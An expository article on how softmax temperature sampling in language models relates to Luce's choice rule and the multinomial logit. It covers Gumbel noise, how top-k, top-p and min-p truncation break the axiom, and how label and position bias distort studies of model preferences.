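# Softmax temperature sampling in language models as a literal logit choice rule

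## Softmax, temperature and Luce's choice rule

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a single letter or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The decoder, the part of the software that selects tokens, then draws one at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text.

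The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the softmax formula in 1959 from an axiom about how individuals choose. In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden made it the core of the multinomial logit model, which economists fit to choices of occupation, housing or means of travel. In that work, the quantities inside the formula stand for how much the chooser values each alternative. A language model that samples its answers therefore follows the same formula that economists use to infer what people prefer. Whether the same inference works for the model depends on what its scores measure and what counts as an alternative.

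### From scores to a sampled token

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, explains how logits are calculated. The network condenses the text so far into a vector, or list of numbers. Every token in the vocabulary also has its own vector, which is fixed after training. The token's logit is the dot product of the two vectors plus a constant for that token, and it can be positive, negative or zero. Given the same text, model weights and numerical conditions, the network computes the same logits each time, so the process is not yet random.

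To get probabilities, the decoder divides every logit by a positive number T, the sampling temperature, exponentiates the results, and divides each by their sum. For a token i with logit zᵢ:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Exponentiation makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one.

Suppose a prompt ends with the words "With breakfast I drink" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, the softmax calculation is as follows.

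| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| tea | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| milk | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 |

The decoder lays the three probabilities end to end on the line from 0 to 1 and generates a pseudo-random number. A number below 0.665 gives "coffee", one between 0.665 and 0.910 gives "tea", and anything higher gives "milk".

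Only differences between logits matter. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would produce exactly the same probabilities, because the common factor exp(10) cancels from top and bottom. For any two tokens the sum cancels as well, which leaves

ln [P(i)/P(j)] = (zᵢ − zⱼ)/T

The left-hand side is the log-odds of one token against the other. At T = 1 it equals the difference between their logits, which is 1 here, so the odds of "coffee" against "tea" are e, or about 2.72, to 1.

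A lower temperature concentrates probability on the token with the highest logit, and a higher one spreads it out. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it divides by T. Software that accepts a setting of zero uses greedy decoding instead, which always picks the token with the highest logit, without random sampling. If a single token has the highest logit, softmax sampling approaches greedy decoding as T approaches zero.

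Hydari and Iqbal warn that the term "logit" can cause confusion because its meaning differs between fields. In machine learning, a logit is the raw score before the softmax. In economics, "logit" refers to the whole model of choice probabilities, and in statistics it is the logarithm of the odds. The only link between these meanings is that, at temperature 1, the difference between two options' raw scores equals the log-odds of choosing one over the other.

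The softmax is also called the Boltzmann distribution, because in statistical physics the same formula gives the probability that a system at temperature T is in a particular state, with minus the state's energy in place of the logit. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026) extend this parallel in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, where they look for phase transitions in generated text. In a language model, though, the formula gives the probability of one token given the text so far, not of a whole text, because each new token changes the context and therefore all the logits at the next step.

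### Luce's axiom and the fixed weights

Luce did not begin with exponentials. He began with a condition on how choice probabilities on a large menu relate to those on a smaller one. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, write it this way. Let P(a, M) be the probability of choosing alternative a from menu M, and let M′ be a smaller menu, taken from M, that still contains a. Then

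P(a, M) = P(a, M′) × Σ P(b, M), where the sum runs over every b in M′

With the three drinks, the probability of choosing "coffee" from the full menu must equal the probability of choosing either "coffee" or "tea" from that menu, times the probability of choosing "coffee" when those two are the only options. The numbers above give 0.910 × 0.731 = 0.665, where 0.731 is 7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718).

Luce's original treatment also required positivity, meaning that every alternative on a menu has a probability above zero. The softmax meets this requirement at any positive temperature because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. Greedy decoding and decoders that cut off unlikely tokens before sampling do not meet it.

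From the two requirements the fixed weights follow in one step. Let A be the menu of all alternatives, and give each alternative the weight v(a) = P(a, A). Apply the axiom with A as the large menu and M as the smaller one, and solve for the probability on the smaller menu:

P(a, M) = v(a) / Σ v(b), where the sum runs over every b in M

Under Luce's choice rule, each alternative has one positive weight that stays the same in every menu, and its probability of being chosen is its share of the menu's total weight. Because the weights are positive, the denominator is never zero. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, restates the theorem with its converse, that any choice probabilities of this form satisfy the axiom. The data determine the weights only up to multiplication by a constant, so doubling all of them leaves the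 probabilities unchanged.

The ratio of the probabilities of two alternatives a and b is v(a)/v(b), because the total weight cancels. The odds between them therefore do not depend on what else is on the menu, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). For example, "coffee" is 2.72 times as likely as "tea" whether or not "milk" is on the menu.

IIA is often wrong about how people choose. McFadden's survey *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) credits the economist Gérard Debreu with the basic objection and illustrates it with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. Suppose that people offered the pony and one bicycle choose each half the time, and that people offered the two bicycles do the same. All three alternatives then have equal weight, so Luce's rule gives each a probability of one third when all three are on offer. One would expect the pony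 to keep its half and the bicycles to split the other half. The rule cannot produce that result because it assigns each alternative a single number, which cannot represent the fact that the two bicycles are nearly identical.

To get from Luce's rule to the softmax, set the weight of each token to

vᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T)

and the two formulas are identical. The translation also runs backwards. Given any set of Luce weights, T times their logarithms will serve as logits. Even the leftover freedom matches: adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every weight by exp(c/T), and neither operation moves a probability.

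This identity has limited significance on a single menu, where any list of positive probabilities satisfies Luce's rule with the probabilities themselves as the weights. The rule can be tested only when the menu changes and the weights must stay fixed. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm give an example in which a chooser picks a over d more often than b over d, but picks b more often than a from the menu of a, b and c. No fixed weights can fit both observations. They also show that some collections of menus overlap too little for any result to contradict the rule.

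### The multinomial logit and random utility

Economists usually write Luce's rule in terms of u(a) = ln v(a), which, unlike v(a), may be negative. The probability of choosing a is then exp(u(a)) divided by the sum of exp(u(b)) over every option b in the menu. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, gave the rule the form economists now apply, in which u is a weighted sum of things the researcher can measure. For a commuter's choice between car, bus and train, these might be the cost and duration of each trip. To fit this model, called multinomial logit, the researcher records many choices and looks for the coefficients on cost and duration that make those choices most probable. McFadden later recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on the psychological work of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce to make the idea practical.

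The psychologist L. L. Thurstone explained where the randomness in choice comes from. In a random utility model, the chooser adds a random disturbance to each alternative's fixed utility and takes the alternative with the highest total. This last step is deterministic, so choices vary from one occasion to the next only because the disturbances do. In 1927, Thurstone assumed that the disturbances were normally distributed.

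McFadden points out that random utilities can be interpreted in two ways with the same mathematics. One person may draw new utilities on each occasion, or the researcher may be drawing people from a population whose members have different but stable tastes. The second interpretation appealed to economists because each individual is consistent. That interpretation has no obvious counterpart for a single language model answering one fixed prompt, where the logits stay the same and only the draw changes.

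Thurstone postulated a hidden process, while Luce only constrained observable frequencies. Yellott recounts how the two approaches were connected. Luce noticed that his rule and Thurstone's normal model make nearly the same predictions for choices between two alternatives. The predictions match exactly if the difference between two disturbances instead follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is the two-alternative softmax. It was still unknown which distribution the disturbances themselves should have, and whether any distribution would work for menus of three or more. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found one that works for menus of every size, a result that Luce and Patrick Suppes reported in 1965.

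### Why Gumbel noise produces the softmax

The distribution Holman and Marley used is now usually named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. Yellott calls it the double exponential and McFadden the Weibull, but the formula is the same. A standard Gumbel variable G falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). The claim is that a decoder would choose each token with exactly its softmax probability if it added independent Gumbel noise, multiplied by T, to every logit and emitted the token with the highest total.

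This proof follows Yellott's, with the temperature added, and turns the contest into a race between alarm clocks. Let E be a waiting time with the standard exponential distribution, so that E exceeds y with probability exp(−y). Then −ln E has the Gumbel distribution, because it falls below x exactly when E exceeds exp(−x), which has probability exp(−exp(−x)). So each token's noise can be written as Gᵢ = −ln Eᵢ, with a separate waiting time for each token.

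The winner is the token with the largest zᵢ + T·Gᵢ. Dividing every total by T leaves the winner unchanged, so one can compare zᵢ/T + Gᵢ instead. Since zᵢ/T is the logarithm of the Luce weight vᵢ, this total equals

ln vᵢ − ln Eᵢ = ln (vᵢ/Eᵢ)

which is largest for the token with the smallest Eᵢ/vᵢ.

Dividing a standard exponential waiting time by vᵢ gives another exponential waiting time, with rate vᵢ. Each token therefore has an alarm clock that goes off at a rate equal to its weight, and the first clock to ring wins. For token i to win at time y, its own clock must ring then, which has density vᵢ·exp(−vᵢy), and every other clock j must still be silent, which has probability exp(−vⱼy). Multiply these together and add up over all times:

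P(i wins) = ∫₀^∞ vᵢ · exp(−y·Σⱼvⱼ) dy = vᵢ / Σⱼvⱼ

With vᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T), this is the softmax. In the breakfast example at T = 1, the clocks ring at rates of 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and the "coffee" clock rings first with probability 7.389/11.107, or 0.665.

The noise is large compared with the gaps in the example. A standard Gumbel variable has a variance of π²/6, or a standard deviation of about 1.28. "Milk" trails "coffee" by only two logits, so it is chosen in about one draw in eleven. T multiplies the standard deviation, so economists would call the sampling temperature the scale of the disturbance.

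If noise is independent and identically distributed, only the Gumbel distribution and its shifted and rescaled versions reproduce Luce's rule once menus include sets of three. For menus of two, Yellott found other distributions that reproduce it, though they are rather artificial. He also derived the Gumbel from a weaker condition than Luce's axiom. If a menu of one coffee, one tea and one milk is replaced with a menu of k identical cups of each, it seems reasonable that the total probability of getting coffee should not change. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this for every k.

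Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, apply the result to token sampling. In their account, the softmax over the vocabulary is a random utility model in which the logits are the utilities and T scales the noise. They stress that an economist studying commuters has to infer utilities from choices, which requires an assumption about the noise, whereas a researcher with access to a language model's internals can read the logits from a single run of the network.

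The equivalence holds only for the choice probabilities. A decoder that picks a token using one pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 adds no noise to any score, yet its choices have the same distribution as those of a decoder that does. Some methods add the noise explicitly. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) uses a Gumbel-based procedure to build "soft tokens", weighted blends of several tokens that go back into the model in place of a single one, and cites Luce's axiom as part of the justification. In either case the disturbance comes from the decoder, at a scale set by whoever runs the model, whereas in studies of people it often stands for an unobserved mood or taste. Calling the logits "utilities" at this stage only labels the terms of an equation. Buchanan and Foster accept this when they treat the conditions for a stable preference as restrictions to test, not as consequences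 of the architecture.

### Repeated answers as data

This matters because researchers use sampled answers as evidence. They often ask a model the same question many times and tabulate the replies. A lopsided split then looks like a strong preference, and an even split looks like indifference or inconsistency.

Buchanan and Foster ask models to choose between two portfolios, for instance one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and another with 12% and 20%, and to reply with a single letter. For proprietary models, whose logits are typically hidden, they repeat each question, count the letters, and estimate the model's risk aversion with the maximum-likelihood methods that economists use on human subjects. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a multinomial logit to a model's choices and uses the coefficients to compute how much the model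 would "pay" for a feature. It rejects the mixed logit, a variant that lets tastes differ between individuals, because one model in one setting is not a population.

Estimating a person's choice probabilities requires repetition. McFadden notes that these probabilities are observable only in the sense that relative frequencies approach them as the number of repetitions grows. When a language model gives a one-token answer, the probabilities are computed before anything is sampled. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) calls the single sampled answer "model choice" and a measure built from the token probabilities "model belief". It proves that the average of many choices converges on the belief, and that the belief is the statistically more efficient estimate. In the breakfast example, a hundred samples would estimate the probability of "coffee" with a standard error of about 0.05, while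 the logits give 0.665 directly. The samples add no further information about the model, because all the differences among them come from the pseudo-random number generator.

Fitting a softmax to such data also involves two temperatures. T is the decoder's setting, while the other is a parameter of the fitted choice model and describes how sharply choices respond to differences in value between the options. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) calls the softmax the Luce–McFadden–Boltzmann rule, after its three separate origins. It writes the fitted temperature as 1/α, where α is the chooser's sensitivity to value, and treats T as an experimental condition whose effect on α has to be measured.

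## In what sense sampled tokens obey Luce's rule by construction

The claim that a language model obeys Luce's choice rule by construction rests on a short argument:

1. The decoder draws each token from the softmax of the logits.
2. A softmax is a Luce rule in which token i has the weight exp(zᵢ/T).
3. When a prompt describes some options and asks for one of them, emitting a token is choosing an option.
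4. The model's choices among options therefore follow Luce's rule.

The statements about the softmax are true of plain sampling, which draws from the whole vocabulary at a positive temperature. They may not hold for the options that the tokens represent. Luce's rule requires each alternative to keep its weight when the menu changes. To change a menu of portfolios, a researcher has to rewrite the prompt, and the network then computes a new logit for every token. The softmax does not ensure that the new logits are consistent with the old ones. The tokens can also change meaning, since "A" may stand for a cautious portfolio in one prompt and a risky one in the next. Many models also give one label or position a higher probability regardless of which option it represents.

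The Gumbel result already covers the part of the argument that concerns tokens. Buchanan and Foster state it as a proposition, that the softmax has an exact random utility form, and call the logits an observed utility index. To connect this index with value, they add an equation:

uᵢ(x) = κ·Vᵢ(x) + ζ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is the logit of token i after the prompt x, and Vᵢ(x) is the value of whatever the token stands for. The constant κ is the logit scale, the number of logit units per unit of value, and is assumed to be the same in every prompt. The last term is the same for all tokens after a given prompt, so it cancels when their logits are compared.

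The proposition follows from the softmax, but the equation is an assumption, and a very weak one as it stands. Because V may vary with the prompt, any set of logits satisfies the equation. It rules out some sets of logits only when further conditions restrict V, for instance by tying the values in one prompt to those in another. Buchanan and Foster test six conditions of rational choice, including transitivity and IIA, and write that these are "not mechanical consequences of the architecture".

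Transitivity holds automatically within one prompt, because each token has a single number and numbers always have a consistent order. Testing it takes three prompts, one comparing a with b, one comparing b with c, and one comparing a with c. IIA also holds automatically while the prompt stays fixed. It becomes an empirical question when the researchers add a third portfolio to the text, and none of their twelve models fully satisfies it there.

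### Forbidding tokens in a fixed prompt

Luce's rule holds exactly when the prompt stays the same and only the set of permitted tokens changes. Decoders can change this set by masking, which sets the logit of a forbidden token to minus infinity, so that its exponential is zero. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, accepts lists of allowed tokens and banned words and applies them before the temperature. The table shows the effect of masking on the next token after "With breakfast I drink", with logits of 2 for "coffee", 1 for "tea" and 0 for "milk", at T = 1.

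| Forbidden token | P(coffee) | P(tea) | P(milk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| milk | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| tea | 0.881 | 0 | 0.119 |
| coffee | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |

Forbidding "milk" lowers the sum of the exponentials from 11.107 to 10.107. That raises the probabilities of "coffee" and "tea" in the same proportion, so the odds between them stay at 2.72 to 1.

This result follows from arithmetic and is not evidence about the model. The network computes the logits before the decoder applies the mask, so even an untrained network with random weights would pass the test. Adding "there is no milk in the house" to the prompt, by contrast, changes the network's input and may shift the logits of "coffee" and "tea" by different amounts.

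The exact rule is useful in practice when a model is supposed to reply "A" or "B". Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so the model will sometimes reply with something else. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two labels. Because the odds between "A" and "B" do not depend on the other tokens, a researcher can either discard the invalid replies or mask everything except the labels and get the same odds.

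A label can also correspond to several tokens, such as "A" with and without a leading space. Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of all the versions. Luce's rule still holds, since the weight of a group of tokens is the sum of its members' weights. However, the ranking of two labels may then depend on the temperature. Suppose two versions of "A" have a logit of 1 each and the only version of "B" has a logit of 1.5. The decoder answers "A" 55% of the time at T = 1 but only 42% of the time at T = 0.5, although "B" is the most probable single token at both temperatures.

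### Why a single menu proves nothing

On a single menu, any chooser who gives every alternative a positive probability fits Luce's rule, because a softmax with the logarithms of those probabilities as its logits reproduces them.

Logits can reproduce the choice probabilities for a single menu even when the chooser breaks Luce's rule. In Debreu's example of a pony and two bicycles, a plausible child picks the pony half the time and each bicycle a quarter of the time. Logits of −0.693, −1.386 and −1.386 reproduce these probabilities. If one bicycle is removed, the same logits imply that the child will pick the pony two-thirds of the time, but the child will still pick it half the time. The weights therefore change between menus, which cannot be detected from the first menu alone.

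Breitmoser (2018), in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit*, distinguishes two ideas that economists often call "logit". In the weaker one, some function v exists whose softmax matches the chooser's probabilities on every menu. Breitmoser calls v the "choice utility" because it rationalises choices after the fact, and notes that when the choices satisfy IIA, the logarithms of the probabilities on the largest menu can always serve as v. In the stronger one, v is a rescaled version of the chooser's true utility, the welfare they get from each alternative. Luce's axiom and positivity together imply only the weaker version. McFadden reached the stronger one by assuming that the log-odds between two alternatives equal the difference in their utilities, which Breitmoser shows amounts to assuming that choices between two alternatives already follow the logit formula.

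Even the exponential in the formula is optional. The Luce weights in the breakfast example, 7.389, 2.718 and 1, can be written as the exponentials of 2, 1 and 0 or as the squares of 2.718, 1.649 and 1. On the first scale, the gap between "coffee" and "tea" equals the gap between "tea" and "milk". On the second, it is about two thirds larger. Choice frequencies cannot be used to decide between the scales, because both give the same probabilities on every menu. Language model software does compute exponentials, so the logit scale has a physical basis that it lacks in studies of people. But that basis concerns only how the software turns scores into probabilities, and it leaves open whether equal gaps in logits are equal gaps in value.

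When a model chooses among options described in a prompt, each prompt is a separate menu with its own logits. Suppose a model picks coffee over tea by two to one when the prompt lists only those drinks, and tea over coffee by two to one when the prompt also lists milk. No fixed weights for coffee and tea could produce both results, but each result taken alone is still a softmax and has an exact random utility form. Buchanan and Foster's proposition is therefore correct for every language model that uses plain softmax sampling, and it is compatible with any pattern of choices across prompts.

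### Three meanings of "literal"

Calling the softmax a literal logit choice rule could mean that its probabilities have the same formula as the multinomial logit. It could also mean that the software adds Gumbel noise to the logits and takes the maximum, as in a random utility model, or that the model is a chooser whose utilities the logits measure. Plain sampling guarantees only the formula. Whether the software adds noise depends on how it is implemented, and whether the model has utilities is a question about the model itself.

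*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) divides decoding into two operations. The decoder first transforms the distribution, for example by changing the temperature or cutting off unlikely tokens, then draws one token from the result. The transformation determines the formula for the token probabilities, so the noise matters only for the draw, which the decoder can make with either a single random number or Gumbel noise.

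The noise method suits graphics processors (GPUs), which handle many tokens in parallel, because it needs no sorting or running totals. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that most modern inference engines, the programs that run trained models, use it for this reason. Modular's *gumbel_sampling_fused_gpu* adds the noise and selects the maximum in one GPU operation. *FlashSampling* (2026) presents a faster version of the method and reports two comparisons, with p-values of 0.776 and 0.181, that are consistent with exact sampling.

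Whether vLLM carries out a random utility procedure can depend on whether the user has supplied a random seed. Its standard routine draws an exponential waiting time for every token and picks the token with the largest ratio of probability to waiting time. This is the race between alarm clocks that proves the Gumbel result. But when a user asks vLLM to cut off unlikely tokens and it runs on a suitable Nvidia GPU, it can pass the job to another library, FlashInfer, which uses rejection sampling, drawing candidates and discarding those that do not qualify. According to comments in the code, the two routines are statistically equivalent, though individual outputs may differ. If the user also supplies a seed, vLLM goes back to the waiting times.

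Speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up generation, departs further from the random utility account. A fast draft predictor proposes a token, and the full model checks it. The vLLM version described in *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) adds the noise to the draft's scores. If the draft gives the token probability q and the full model gives it p, the decoder accepts it with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. After a rejection, it draws a new token with probability proportional to the amount by which p exceeds q. Acceptance contributes the smaller of p and q to each token's probability and the new draw contributes the remainder of p, so the output follows the full model's softmax exactly, even though an accepted token was not chosen by adding noise to the full model's logits and taking the largest.

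Counting the answers to a fixed prompt cannot show which method produced them, but the methods differ in how a single draw changes when the menu changes. Suppose the decoder looks up the number 0.70 in the breakfast example. "Coffee" occupies the line up to 0.665, so the result is "tea". With "milk" forbidden, "coffee" extends to 0.731 and the same number gives "coffee", so removing a drink that would not have been chosen changes the choice. This cannot happen with stored Gumbel noise, because if "tea" had the highest total of the three, it still has the highest total when "milk" is removed.

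*Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this property to generate counterfactual versions of student writing. It records the noise behind a text, changes the model's input, and applies the same noise to the new logits. Karvonen and colleagues use shared noise to check whether a company is running the model it advertises. The checker repeats the computation with the company's seed, and in their tests over 98% of the tokens match exactly.

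The noise in these systems is recoverable, but it comes from the seed and the random number generator. The same seed would give the same noise to any other model with a vocabulary of the same size, so finding the noise in the code is no evidence that the logits are utilities. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* blurs this distinction when it justifies Gumbel noise on the grounds that Luce's axiom makes selection probabilities reflect "the true relative preferences among items". The "utilities" in that argument are the token probabilities themselves, so the argument shows only that the decoder selects tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

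### How truncation breaks the rule

Many decoders sample from only part of the vocabulary. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in descending order of probability until their total probability reaches at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Aboulalaâ explains that without this truncation, if implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. He describes top-p, with p between 0.9 and 0.95, as the default in deployed chat systems.

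Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the top-p threshold is 0.75. The first two add up to 0.8, so the decoder keeps only those and never emits the third. If the first token is masked before truncation, the other three rescale to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The second and third now add up to 0.9, so the decoder keeps both and emits the third token one time in three. vLLM applies masking and truncation in this order.

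Luce's axiom fails here. Under the axiom, the third token's probability on the full menu should equal its probability on the smaller menu (1/3) times the chance that the full menu yields one of the smaller menu's tokens (0.375). The product is 0.125, but the token's actual probability on the full menu is zero. Buchanan and Foster therefore set top-p to 1, which turns truncation off.

An experimenter who leaves truncation on can badly misjudge a model. If the softmax assigns "A" a probability of 0.92 and "B" 0.08, a decoder with top-p set to 0.9 outputs "A" every time. The replies suggest an absolute preference, although the softmax odds are only 11.5 to 1. The reported probabilities may not match the replies either. By default, vLLM calculates them from the original logits, before any masking, temperature or truncation, so it would report 0.08 for "B" even though "B" is never sampled.

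### Luce's model with zero probabilities

Economists have found the same difficulty in modeling human choice. *General Luce Model* (Echenique and Saito, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who always chooses wine over soda but sometimes chooses soda over beer. Luce's model cannot represent these choices, because if she never chooses soda over wine, soda's weight must be zero, and then she should never choose it from any menu.

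In the general Luce model, each alternative has a fixed positive weight, and each menu has a subset of alternatives that the chooser might pick. An alternative in the subset is chosen with probability equal to its share of the subset's weight, and the others have probability zero. Any decoder that keeps some tokens and rescales their probabilities fits this description. The odds between two tokens are then the same on every menu where both are kept. In the four-token example, the odds of the first token over the second are 5 to 3 on the full menu, and the odds of the second over the third are 2 to 1 when the first is masked. Multiplying these gives odds of 10 to 3 for the first over the third wherever both are kept, which matches their original probabilities of 0.5 and 0.15.

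The general model does not restrict which alternatives survive. In Echenique and Saito's two-stage model, an alternative drops out only if another one on the menu dominates it, and whether one alternative dominates another does not depend on the rest of the menu. In their threshold model, dominance also depends on the weights. An alternative drops out when the largest weight on the menu is more than 1 + α times its own, for a fixed α ≥ 0.

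Their paper is not about language models, but we can check the common truncation rules against these definitions. The table gives the probability of the third token on four menus. It also includes min-p sampling, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the highest one.

| Permitted tokens | No truncation | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.75 | Min-p, fraction 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
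| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1, 3 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.214 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0 |

Top-k sampling with k = 2 does not fit the two-stage model. When only two tokens are permitted, both survive, so no token dominates another. Yet top-k removes the least likely one when three are permitted.

Top-p fails in a stranger way, because adding a token that is never chosen can raise another token's probability. When only the first and third tokens are available, the first has 77% of the probability, which is enough to reach the limit alone, so the third is dropped. When the fourth is also available, the first token's share falls to 71%, and the decoder has to keep the third to reach the limit. The fourth is dropped, but the third token's probability has risen from zero to 23%. In the two-stage model, a token that the first one dominates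 would stay excluded whatever other tokens were available.

Min-p is exactly the threshold model. With a fraction of 0.4, a token drops out when the leading token is more than 2.5 times as probable, so α is 1.5. Greedy decoding also fits, with α = 0, if no two tokens tie for the highest logit.

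## Label tokens and positions are not the options themselves

Even with truncation turned off, the softmax compares the tokens "A" and "B" rather than the portfolios they label. The log-odds gap between the tokens combines the difference in value between the two options, a bias towards one of the letters, and a bias towards a position, such as first place in the list. If a model answers "A" 88% of the time, it may favour the portfolio labelled A, or it may answer "A" to most questions of this kind.

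### Asking twice with the options swapped

Researchers usually isolate the value by asking each question twice, swapping the contents of A and B the second time. Let d be the content gap, the part of the log-odds gap that comes from the options themselves, and let b be the combined pull towards the letter A and the first position. The A-minus-B gaps in the two prompts are

original: g₁ = d + b

swapped: g₂ = −d + b

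The swap reverses the sign of d but does not change b, so the content gap d is (g₁ − g₂)/2 and the pull b is (g₁ + g₂)/2.

Suppose the logit gap between "A" and "B" is 2.0 when A is a cautious portfolio and B a risky one, and 0.4 after the swap. The content gap is then 0.8, which corresponds to choosing the cautious portfolio 69% of the time at T = 1, and the pull toward "A" is 1.2. Averaging the raw choice rates gives 64% instead, because the model picks the cautious portfolio 88% of the time when it is A and 40% of the time when it is B. Greedy decoding would return "A" both times, so the model would look indifferent between the portfolios.

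The average understates the preference because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 100%. A strong pull moves one rate towards 100% and the other towards zero, so their average approaches 50% whatever the content gap is. With the same content gap of 0.8 and a pull of 5, the average would be 51%. Averaged choice rates therefore understate preferences most in the models with the strongest pull and are a poor basis for comparing models.

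With more than two options, researchers can rotate the contents through the labels until each option has appeared once under every letter. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) averaged the probabilities over such rotations in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* and noticed that the result was much flatter than the original distribution, as the arithmetic above predicts. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and then converting back avoids this flattening and extends the half-difference to any number of options.

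### Choosing between identical portfolios

Buchanan and Foster based their experiment on mirrored pairs. They tested seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. None was a reasoning model. The portfolios came from a grid of 170, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Each prompt ended with the words "I choose Option" so that the next token would be the answer. They set the temperature to 1 and, for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, whose logits are hidden, sampled each prompt 20 to 50 times.

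They also ran a placebo test, in which A and B were the same portfolio. A chooser with no pull towards either label would split evenly. They measured the departure from an even split with a reflexivity index, named after the axiom that anything is as good as itself:

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

The index is 1 when the two letters are equally likely and 0 when one letter has all the probability. At T = 1 it equals 2/(1 + exp|g|), where g is the difference between the two letters' logits.

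Scores ranged from 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B (a split of about 58 to 42) to 0.000 for Gemma 4 31B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. No proprietary model scored above 0.072. The score also depends on the prompt's wording. Listing the same figures in a compact format raised Ministral 3 8B's score from 0.088 to 0.725, while a neutral rewording lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 0.797 to 0.173.

A bias toward one label or position doesn't matter when the two portfolios are identical, because either answer selects the same thing. To find out when the bias changes which portfolio is chosen, Buchanan and Foster counted how often the open-weight models favoured the same slot in both layouts. This happens whenever the bias is stronger than the model's preference between the portfolios' contents.

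| Type of pair | Average content gap, in logits | Choices fixed by position |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 6.1 | 0% |
| One portfolio has a higher return but also higher risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| The fitted utility function rates both equally | 1.8 | 42% |

The zero is reliable because it covers 1,260 comparisons. On the equal-utility pairs, the share ranged from 27% for Gemma 2 9B to 59% for Llama 3.1 70B. The paper's main text understates the problem by saying that the models show position bias only when the portfolios are identical. The 14% on ordinary trade-offs contradicts that, and the paper estimates risk aversion from those pairs.

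The table also shows why studies of the same model can disagree. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* found little or no order bias in GPT-4o, yet the model's reflexivity in the placebo test was only 0.009. The paper's options differed in price and other features, and such differences can easily outweigh a bias that determines the choice when the options are identical.

### A pull that changes from pair to pair

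Buchanan and Foster used trade-off pairs to estimate the average pull in each open-weight model. If the pull were constant, it would be just as strong between identical portfolios and would determine the reflexivity index. The table compares that predicted index with the measured one, and the last column converts the measured index back into logits.

| Model | Average pull towards A on trade-offs | Reflexivity if the pull were constant | Measured reflexivity | Size of pull implied by measured reflexivity |
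|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.57 | 0.72 | 0.000 | over 10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.38 | 0.40 | 0.001 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.014 | 4.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.088 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.269 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.797 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.836 | 0.3 |

In the first four models, the pull between identical portfolios is many times the average pull on trade-offs. Part of this difference may come from averaging, because pulls towards A on some pairs cancel pulls towards B on others. Qwen3 8B, for example, had an average pull of 0.30 towards A on one sample of pairs and about 0.99 towards B on others. But when Buchanan and Foster grouped the pairs by how hard the choice should be, the average pull differed between groups by less than one logit in every model, which is far too little to explain a pull of 7.7.

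The mirrored design still cancels the pull toward a label or position when that pull differs from pair to pair, provided it is the same in both layouts of a given pair. For example, if a model gave slightly more weight to whatever it read first, the pull would be stronger for pairs where both options were attractive, but swapping the options would still remove it. If the pull is b₁ in one layout and b₂ in the other, the estimated content gap is off by (b₁ − b₂)/2, and the two prompts alone are not enough to detect the error.

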